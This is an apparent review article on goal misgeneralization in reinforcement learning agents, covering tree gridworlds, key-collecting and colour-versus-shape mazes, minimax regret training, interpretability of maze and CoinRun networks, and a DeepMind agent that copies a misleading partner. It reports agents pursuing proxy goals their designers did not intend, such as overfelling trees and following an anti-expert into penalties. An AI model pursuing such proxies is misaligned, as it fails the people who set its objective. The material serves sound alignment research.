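- **C:** After a long period of almost no reward, affinity is close to zero when one to three trees are left. Trees and reward begin to recover.
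- **D:** Affinity is close to zero with up to six trees and rises sharply from seven. The grids usually have six to nine trees.

Until just before B, the agent was so bad at felling trees that getting faster always increased its reward. Its experience was therefore equally consistent with two goals, felling trees as fast as possible and felling them sustainably. Anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen it reach its highest level so far just before the collapse. The number of trees would have been a better warning, because it was already falling.

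By point D in the same run, the agent had learned to spare trees under the same reward. This suggests that the training objective favoured restraint and that the agent had not yet learned it at B. It is less likely that the agent discounted future reward so steeply that the last tree was worth taking.

Recovery depended on the tiny chance that an empty grid would grow a new tree. This takes a million steps on average in a single empty grid, but if all 256 copies were empty, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps. In a variant where that chance was zero ($r_{\min} = 0$), the agent again felled every tree and never recovered. An agent that learns restraint only from the results of overfelling then has no trees left to conserve. Designers who foresaw the problem might avoid it by starting some copies with only one or two trees, so that the agent encounters scarcity before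 it is skilled enough to cause it everywhere.

The curve shows one randomly picked run, and Shah and colleagues say that runs with other seeds gave similar results. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a project for a course on AI alignment, describes an unfinished outside attempt to check this. It reports that the original team had released no code for this environment. Its author rebuilt the game from the published description, with richer graphics, and trained a PPO agent on it for about 100,000 steps, but had not yet tried to reproduce the collapse. Shah and colleagues designed both gridworlds to demonstrate the failure, so the two cases show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

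### A wrong goal or an outdated estimate?

Keys were valuable in training because they opened chests. One could therefore argue that the agent still has the intended goal of opening chests and merely overestimates how useful keys are. Likewise, the agent with too many shields might only be trying to avoid monsters, based on an outdated estimate of the danger.

These cases count as goal misgeneralization whether the agent has an outdated estimate of how useful keys are or values keys for their own sake, because the definitions concern only behaviour. The difference matters a lot for correcting the agent. Better information about what keys are good for should fix an outdated estimate, but an agent that valued keys for their own sake could use the same information to find more of them.

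The published tests can't easily separate the two. The agent in Keys and Chests had fixed weights during the test and no memory of earlier frames, so it couldn't have revised an estimate whatever evidence it met. A fairer test would use an agent with memory, let it finish several levels with keys left over, and measure whether it then collects fewer.

Another test would place an agent that already has a key between a chest and a second key, both equally close. If the agent values keys only because they open chests, a second key can't be worth more to it than the chest it might open later. It should then open the chest first, even if it badly overestimates keys. An agent that values keys in themselves might take the second key first. The agent's habit of leaving the last chest until it has all the keys seems to suggest that it values keys in themselves. But this is weak evidence, because with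 a discount factor of 0.999, a short delay barely reduces the value of the chest's reward.

Neither reading explains well why the agent chases the keys in its inventory display. It already has those keys, so picking them up again wouldn't help it open chests or own more keys. A simple habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains it better. Tree Gridworld does fit the idea of a poor estimate quite well, because the agent changed its behaviour after experiencing the consequences.

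A recent experiment with a language model rules out one version of the objection, that the agent lacks information about what a key is for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, and the model could see the whole grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the key made no difference.

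Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The case only loosely parallels the trained game agents, because nobody has identified training feedback that taught the model to value keys. The model was also only weakly drawn to the key. Without the door, about 97% of its moves were optimal and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the 75% figure covers a small number of moves. Even a random move would often have gone towards the key.

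## Retraining the same agent with other seeds and other data

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent could learn either what the reward looked like or where it was. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where the agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. The test levels contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting levels where it had to cross the red line to reach it.

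This result is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. If they wanted it to seek yellow things, it did well, and the training reward is consistent with both goals. The result mainly shows which goal the agent tends to pursue when its training doesn't distinguish between them, so it matters whether a retrained agent would tend to pursue the same one. Langosco and colleagues say that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, but they give no breakdown by seed for this maze.

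### Lines the agent couldn't see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) set out to reproduce the result and found a flaw in the original maze. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can vanish. The line vanished in about half of 100 sampled levels, and the gem in about 20%.

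Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this makes the original result relatively weak. A rough calculation suggests that the agent still has some preference for yellow. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and the agent goes to the visible object if it sees only one and picks at random if it sees neither. Both objects are then visible in 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent that preferred lines would reach the gem in 45% of levels, an agent with no preference in 65%, and an agent that preferred yellow in 85%. The reported 89% is closest to the figure for an agent that preferred yellow.

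To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

### One hundred seeds

The first 100 agents all trained on the yellow line and differed only in their seed, which also set the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 new levels.

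The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To find out how often, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. They therefore treated a score of 80% as full preference.

The researchers also recorded how many steps the agents took to reach an object, because a different seed can change an agent's skill as well as its goal. Trained agents needed about 4 steps, and an agent that moved at random needed 96. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports success rates from 26% to 67% across 20 seeds in another gridworld.

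Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line and kept their skills, although several had no preference. The original finding was therefore fairly stable on the original test. But when a green line replaced the red one, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. Different seeds had produced agents with different preferences, but these differences were mostly not visible in the test with the red line.

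### How the image encoding creates a preference

The agent receives each image as three colour channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so the yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find it in either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the choice is arbitrary and varies with the seed. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

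| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that uses only the green channel can seem to change its preference while following the same rule. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem and goes there, so it seems to prefer colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both, but the line looks exactly like the one from training, so it goes to the line and seems to prefer shape. Its "preference for colour" is partly an artefact of the encoding, because the agent can't detect the red line, which people see as a line in the wrong colour.

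The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread across the channels, which may be why red and green lines gave such different results. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red and a green line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

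If the explanation is right, the agents that most prefer green lines to red ones should also most prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated, with an R² of 0.56, so one accounts for 56% of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger correlation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as colour.

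The choice of channel explains much of the colour preference but not all of it. Another 100 agents trained on a red line against black, which is visible only in the red channel. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that channel, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead, they split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why. The green in the yellow line may have deterred some agents, since agents from this group also seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because those lines looked like walls.

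### A search for outliers

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels and so allows more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for unusual behaviour. Only one agent was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two others were indifferent between white and yellow lines, as if they ignored the blue channel.

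With 1,000 levels per choice, the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. A preference as strong as the gem-seeking agent's therefore isn't a fluke of the test levels, even though a search through so many measurements will always turn up something odd. Someone who had trained only a handful of agents would probably never have seen one with such a preference.

### Mixed goals in a single agent

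A single agent's goal can also vary from one level to the next. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment where they could tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine it.

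An average preference can be misleading if the agent's choice depends on details of the level. A maze agent that chooses the gem in half of the levels might be indifferent, or it might always choose the gem when, say, the nearest wall is on the left. To distinguish the two, experimenters could make small changes to a level and see which ones reliably switch the agent's choice.

### Training on one goal after another

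An agent's earlier training can also affect which goal it pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 learned one goal and then another. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

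The agents' choices were fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Shape mattered more than colour here, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. Brown and Young attribute this to the built-in biases of their neural network architecture. The image encoding may also have contributed. On a white or grey floor, red, blue and black objects all look equally dark in the green channel, so an agent that relied on that channel could tell them apart only by shape.

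Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. Training on an object raises both weights until its value reaches a target. In the following invented example, the target is 4, all weights start at 0 and both weights rise equally fast.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
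|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After training on the red cross, the agent already gives the black cross a value of 2 because of its shape. The second stage has to add only 2 more, which it splits evenly between black and cross. Red keeps its weight because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent then values the red cross at 5 and the black cross at 4, so it would favour its old goal over the newer one.

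The full model lets some features gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each combination of goals. Their general patterns are more credible because they cover many combinations, but any one agent's behaviour might be due as much to its seed as to its training history.

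### Average return and worst-case regret

Designers can make the learned goal depend less on chance by adding training levels where the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls these distinguishing levels. Besides the corner maze and Keys and Chests, the paper uses a maze called Cheese on a Dish, inspired by the maze with the yellow line. The mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, which normally lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish are apart, and reaching either ends the episode.

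Here too, the encoding affected which goal the agent learned. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the dish's position six input channels and the cheese's only one, to push the agent towards the wrong goal. When each had one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust to goal misgeneralization when few levels distinguished the two goals.

Ordinary training maximizes the expected return $V(\pi;\theta)$, averaged over training levels $\theta$ with distribution $\Lambda$. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the largest regret $G(\pi;\theta)$ on any level:

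$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[V(\pi;\theta)\right] \qquad\qquad \min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta}\; G(\pi;\theta)$$

When levels that distinguish the dish from the intended goal are rare, a mouse that always goes to the dish loses so little average return that ordinary training may still produce this behavior. But if the mouse gets a return of 0 on such a level when it could have got 1, its maximum regret is 1, even if only one level in a billion is of this kind.

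The paper proves that if a policy's maximum regret across levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable maximum, its average return on any mix of those levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy could play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum is 0. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average. If the agent can't see everything that matters, there may be no policy that is best on every level, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

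Training on the levels with the lowest return, a seemingly simpler alternative, produced agents that couldn't solve even ordinary levels of the corner maze. The adversary typically filled about 80% of its collection with levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No agent can score on those levels, so they have no regret and the agent learns nothing from them.

The table compares ordinary training with the strongest regret-based method, which edits levels and knows the best possible return on each.

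| Share of distinguishing levels | Ordinary training | Strongest regret-based method |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong goal in all three gridworlds | Intended goal only if its edits can create such levels |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | Wrong goal in all three | Intended goal in all three |
| 1% | Intended goal only in Cheese on a Dish | Intended goal in all three |
| About 10% | Intended goal in all three | Intended goal in all three |

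The results in the right-hand column are optimistic because a separate program calculated the best possible return on every level, which is feasible in a small gridworld but not in most real tasks. When the methods had to estimate that return from the agent's own best attempts, they needed more distinguishing levels, especially in Keys and Chests.

Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually corrected the agent's goal after 200 million steps. With even fewer distinguishing levels, ordinary training achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

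The main results are averages over several seeds, which could hide an occasional agent that learned the wrong goal.

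## Whether the agents have goals or shallow heuristics

Accounts of these experiments usually describe the agent as having a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, says the CoinRun agent learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". A sceptic could reply that this goal is only the observer's summary of the behaviour, and that the network might contain only shallow heuristics, such as "press right when the ground ahead is clear".

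Both descriptions fit the same videos, but they lead to different predictions. Suppose someone blocks the mouse's usual route to the corner and leaves only a long detour that starts in the opposite direction. An agent that represents the corner as its target might find the detour, while an agent with only local habits would probably get stuck. The difference also matters for safety, because habits tend to break down in very unfamiliar situations, whereas a goal could persist.

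We can read the rules that some policies follow. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of if-then questions. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid and the lava never moved. The tree contained a rule that worked only for that layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is a better example of capability misgeneralization. The CoinRun and maze agents kept their skills, but their networks are much harder to read, so researchers have had to test them indirectly.

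### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agent's critic, which predicts reward, separately from its actor, which chooses the moves. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted reward was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

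The actor was tested with a permeable end wall. An agent that aimed for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running right. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's proxy was therefore "move right", while the critic's was "be at the wall".

This is evidence against a single inner goal that guides both the actor and the critic, and it means that "go to the end of the level" doesn't quite describe the actor. But the critic only makes predictions, so its error looks more like a wrong prediction than a competing goal. Neither part had seen the space behind the wall in training, and they may simply have extrapolated differently.

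Jacob Hilton, who had co-written an earlier study of vision in CoinRun agents, found that the interpretability experiments in an early account of this work used two slightly different versions of CoinRun. The network had trained on the original version, but the levels with a moved coin came from the Procgen version, so the images were less familiar to the network than the experimenters may have realized. The published paper describes its CoinRun levels as Procgen levels, so this mismatch may not affect the 950-image test.

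Hilton's other point does apply to that test. A coin can lose its influence on the value estimate because the early layers respond to it less or because the later layers give it less weight. Hilton guessed that both were involved, but he still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### When a path counts as goal-directed

Researchers can settle such questions by calculation, using the definition that compares agents with devices. Langosco and colleagues applied it to four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The table's second column shows how likely agents are to produce each kind of path, and the third column shows the same for devices. Lower numbers mean the path is more likely.

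| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Printed probability of an agent | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |
| Direct to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | 0.047 |
| Direct to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |

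The last column assumes that agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, which gives

$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

For the random moves, the rounded entries give 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047, instead of the printed 0.0674. Rounding could explain the gap, because a true difference of 2.63 between the two entries would give the printed value.

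The formula sorts the four kinds of path as intended, but the experimenters scripted the paths rather than taking them from a trained network. They modelled the misgeneralizing path on what they had seen their maze agents do. The table therefore shows that the formula can sort clear cases, but it doesn't show that trained agents have goals.

The verdict also depends on what counts as a device. The devices here register only what kind of square is ahead and choose one of four directions. The formula would attribute a straight run to the right across empty squares to a device, because a quarter of all possible devices go right whenever the square ahead is empty, while only one of about 400 possible goals lies at the end of the run, and the two mixtures treat random slips the same way. An agent that runs right on flat ground would therefore count as having no goal, and only its handling of obstacles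 could change the verdict. If the devices could also follow rules such as "jump when there's a pit ahead", some of its obstacle handling would no longer count as goal-directed either.

### A mouse with two destinations

The maze agents allow a more detailed test. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of them, each with cheese placed within a different-sized region in the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the agent trained with a 5-by-5 region. In new mazes, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and in certain mazes it reaches neither.

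Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 sampled mazes and kept the 5,239 where the cheese was outside the training region and the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so its goal isn't simply to reach the corner. That makes sense, because going to the exact corner would often have earned no reward in training. The agents trained with the cheese in a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region ignored cheese outside the 5-by-5 area, so the original description still holds for them.

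The mouse's choice also depends on the maze. Mini and colleagues tried to predict it from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

A statistical model with these three inputs predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes it hadn't been fitted to. Guessing "cheese" every time would be right in 71.4%, so using the distances removes a little over a third of the errors. This supports the claim that the layout influences which destination the mouse pursues. The remaining errors may reflect other features or chance, since the mouse's moves are partly random and it ran each maze only once.

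Mini and colleagues also argue that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that planned the best route would be influenced only by the number of steps. If straight-line distance also matters, seeing cheese nearby may trigger the pursuit. The next table shows how accurate the predictions are when each distance is left out.

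| Distances in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The evidence for a visual trigger seems weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, partly because that distance is closely correlated with the number of steps (0.886). Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis for the 13 agents with training regions from 3-by-3 to 15-by-15. The straight-line distance from the fork had no effect in three agents and a slightly reversed effect in one, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13. Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

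The distance from the cheese to the corner is the most informative of the three. It also measures how much a maze differs from the training mazes, so the result could mean that the agent's cheese-seeking skill fades in unfamiliar conditions rather than that a second goal takes over.

### Inside the maze network

The maze network processes the image in stages, and each stage produces a set of number grids called channels. About halfway through, there are 128 channels, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found 11 whose activity tracked the cheese's location in the maze.

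To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they recorded the 11 channels' values in one maze and pasted them into the network while it processed another. Across 200 mazes, values from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for values from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The gap shows that the channels influence the mouse partly through the position of the cheese, and the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too. A new cheese position often calls for the same first move, so the 40% shouldn't be expected to be near 100%.

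A comparison with randomly chosen channels gave weaker results. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, pasting values into the 11 selected channels shifted the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the shifts were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. As predicted, only the selected channels produced a larger shift when the cheese position was random. But if these channels depended only on cheese position, the 0.88% shift should have been close to zero. Mini and colleagues suspect they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour in general.

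They could also steer the mouse by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in one of the 11 channels. This often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze and made it ignore the real cheese. That is hard to explain with fixed links from cue to action, and it suggests that part of the network represents a target location and other parts find a way there. However, the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right, and moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than the edit did, so the network probably has other ways to track the cheese.

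The final layers look more like a set of shallow heuristics. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a project from a training course, found late channels that seem to represent "go up" or "go right". When the cheese was in the training region, channel 121 was strongly active almost only when the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went up at 95% of 1,000 forks where the channel was strongly active, but that was the way to the cheese at only 39% of them. The project proposes that many such components each favor a direction and that the last layers add up their contributions.

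Switching off channel 121 raised the mouse's success from 40% to 52% in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This shows that the channel causes upward moves. It is weaker evidence about the mouse's goal, because the mouse starts in the bottom left, and almost anything that discouraged it from going up might help it reach the cheese.

A general habit of going up can't explain everything, though. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese and built a maze where the way to the corner led left at a point where the mouse could also go up. The network gave left a probability of 96%. They also tested whether the mouse might head for the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. If so, a mouse placed in the corner should set off for the cheese, but the network gave moves towards it a probability of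 less than 10%. Each test used a single maze, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit a pull towards a place better than a preferred direction or a first step in a longer plan.

### Belief or motivation

One objection to the term "goal channels" is that the 11 channels may encode where the cheese is, not a desire to get it. Changing them would then be like moving a restaurant's sign, which redirects hungry people without changing their appetite. The group's earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, supports this reading. It describes the channels as passing messages about the cheese's location to goal-oriented circuits elsewhere.

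Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity as the mouse moved through the maze greatly reduced cheese-seeking, and the mouse often behaved exactly as if the cheese were absent. Adding the vector had no effect. If it represented appetite, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but a stronger signal that cheese is present would change little in a network that already detects it.

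A standard reply is that both definitions of goal misgeneralization concern behaviour, so the case counts whatever the channels encode. That justifies the label but does not establish what the mouse would do in a new situation. Information about the cheese can also redirect the mouse only if something in the network uses it to choose a path, so the objection places the motivation in another part of the network without showing that there is none.

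An apparent preference can also come from how an agent perceives its environment. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, for example, found agents that detected their target through one arbitrary colour channel.

Some agents seem to choose their target by following a routine. A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarized in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, examined a smaller network trained on Heist. The agent had to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to reach a gem behind locked doors. When the locks were removed and the agent could freely reach the gem and all three keys, it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time.

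The network used the same channels for all the objects, at different levels of activity. Strongly negative values marked the places the agent had yet to visit, and these values rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every value in one layer, the agent went for the green key first in 94% of trials, perhaps because the change made the network's state resemble a later stage of the game. Such large shifts may not work through the network's normal mechanism, according to the thesis. In a gentler test, the experimenter set the activity in chosen regions to zero, which is a normal value, and the agent avoided those regions every time.

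The Heist agent therefore seems to pursue targets in a fixed order, largely regardless of whether each one is still useful. Describing it as wanting the blue key would predict its first move well, but would not account for how its choice of target depends on the stage of the game.

### One wrong goal, several goals or none

A single wrong goal describes the behaviour of the CoinRun agent well, and also that of the mouse trained with cheese only in the exact corner. It does not describe the mouse trained with cheese placed within a 5-by-5 region, which found the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

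Mini and colleagues conclude that this mouse has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. On its own, the distance from the fork to the corner predicted the mouse's choice no better than guessing "cheese" every time. This favours context-dependent goals over a single, more complicated goal, in which the mouse values both the cheese and the corner and prefers whichever is closer. A mouse with that goal would also switch between them from maze to maze, but its choice should depend partly on the distance to the corner. However, testing one variable at a time could miss a joint effect.

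The hypothesis that an agent has no goal at all is harder to test, because even a planner is made up of simple operations at a low enough level. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. Tests of internals need an independent way to identify which networks have goals. The paper criticizes one approach that trained classifiers to recognize networks that had learned from sparse feedback, on the assumption that those networks were goal-directed. The classifiers can detect goal-directedness only to the extent that this assumption is correct.

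Behavioural tests also rest on strong assumptions. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent pursues it optimally, generalizes perfectly and acts in a fully observable world that the experimenter can freely redesign. The mazes are fully observable and experimenters can redesign them, but a mouse that sometimes reaches neither the cheese nor the corner isn't pursuing either optimally.

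Researchers can measure how strongly an agent pursues each candidate goal, which avoids a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use, so even a weak agent can be fully goal-directed. On such a scale, the CoinRun agent should score much higher for moving right than for collecting coins. The method needs a separate measure of the agent's capabilities, and it doesn't show how the network produces its behaviour.

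Brown and Young focus on predicting what an agent will do in an environment it hasn't seen, given how it was trained. By that standard, a goal is worth attributing to an agent if it predicts new behaviour better than an equally simple list of habits does. The goal "move right" meets this standard for the CoinRun agent, even behind the wall. For the mouse, a pull towards the corner combined with a pull towards cheese that is stronger when the cheese is close predicts behaviour better than either goal alone.

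None of this shows that the agents plan. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate a network that has learned to search for ways to achieve an objective. But networks that play simple games can learn to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning mechanism inside a recurrent network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Recurrence lets the network carry a partly built plan from one step to the next. The CoinRun and maze agents have no memory between frames, so they must choose each move from the current image alone.

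## An unplanned case of agents that follow a misleading partner

The coin and maze agents had no memory, so they could not notice during a test that their reward had stopped. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained an agent to pick up a task by watching a partner who knows it, which they call cultural transmission. This agent could have noticed a loss of reward, because it has a memory and receives its latest reward as an input, but it copied the partner's mistakes.

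Edward Hughes, a corresponding author on the paper, pointed the case out to Shah and colleagues, who then ran further tests on the same agent. The agent's failure was unplanned, unlike the failures in the gridworlds with shields and trees.

### The spheres and the expert

The agent moves through a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground and obstacles, and has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden cyclic order. The reward follows three rules:

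- The first sphere always gives 1 point.
- Each later sphere in the right order gives another point, and the agent may go round the circuit in either direction.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the agent continues as if that sphere were its first.

With five spheres, a random guess at the whole order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. Under these rules, an agent that kept picking its next sphere at random would be right about 40% of the time and lose 0.2 points per visit on average. Agents that trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres.

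During training, the partner is a bot scripted to follow the correct order. It appears and disappears at random, on average between 2 and 40 times in a 1,800-step episode, so the agent has to remember the order as well as follow the bot. Only the agent's own visits affect its reward.

The agent senses the world through 196 simulated laser beams. Each beam returns the type and distance of the first object it hits, plus the colour if that object is a sphere. The network also receives the reward from the previous step and has a recurrent memory. Its weights stay fixed during a test, but it can use this memory to change its behaviour within an episode.

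Besides the reward, training used an auxiliary loss, which the team calls an attention loss, to measure the network's error in predicting the partner bot's position relative to the agent. This loss has ten times the weight of the main reinforcement learning loss and is zero when the bot is hidden. The bot's true position is used only to compute the loss and is never an input to the network. Without this loss, agents treated the bot as background noise and scored 0.

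### A curriculum that kept the agent dependent

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent relied on the expert with a score they call CT, for cultural transmission:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's own score, and the $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20, 0 and 10 in those conditions, which gives a CT of 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order scores 20, 0 and 20, which gives a CT of 1. An agent that can work out the order alone scores about the same in all three conditions, so its CT is near 0.

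In a small, flat world with four spheres, agents learned first to follow the bot, then to remember the order, and finally to find it by experiment without the bot. The team wanted agents that learn from others, so it avoided the last stage. A program made the worlds harder when CT rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, so that watching the bot continued to bring more reward than working alone. Training took more than 300 hours, at about 4 million steps an hour.

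The program varied seven features of the task, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the bot's speed and how often it disappeared, but the bot always visited the spheres in the correct order. "Visit the spheres in the correct order" and "do what the bot does" therefore earned the same reward whenever the bot was visible.

The designers list this behaviour as a safety limitation and call it a case of "objective misgeneralisation". One could object that they got what they wanted, an agent that imitates faithfully, since they chose which version of the agent to analyse partly by its CT and present the copied mistakes as evidence that information passes from the partner to the agent. But the reward supports their label, because following a partner to a wrong sphere would have lost the agent a point in training.

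### Tests with a wrong demonstration

The original paper plots one episode for each of four tests. Shah and colleagues added partners that stayed for the whole episode, including a bot that acts at random and an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order.

| Tested by | Condition | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | No partner | Failed to solve the task |
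| Bhoopchand and colleagues | Correct partner for 900 steps, then none | Continued in the correct order |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | Wrong partner for 900 steps, then none | Continued in the wrong order |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | Correct partner for 900 steps, then a wrong one | Followed the partner into the wrong order |
| Shah and colleagues | Anti-expert throughout | Kept following and collected penalties |
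| Shah and colleagues | View of the world flipped vertically | Got stuck near the top of the map |

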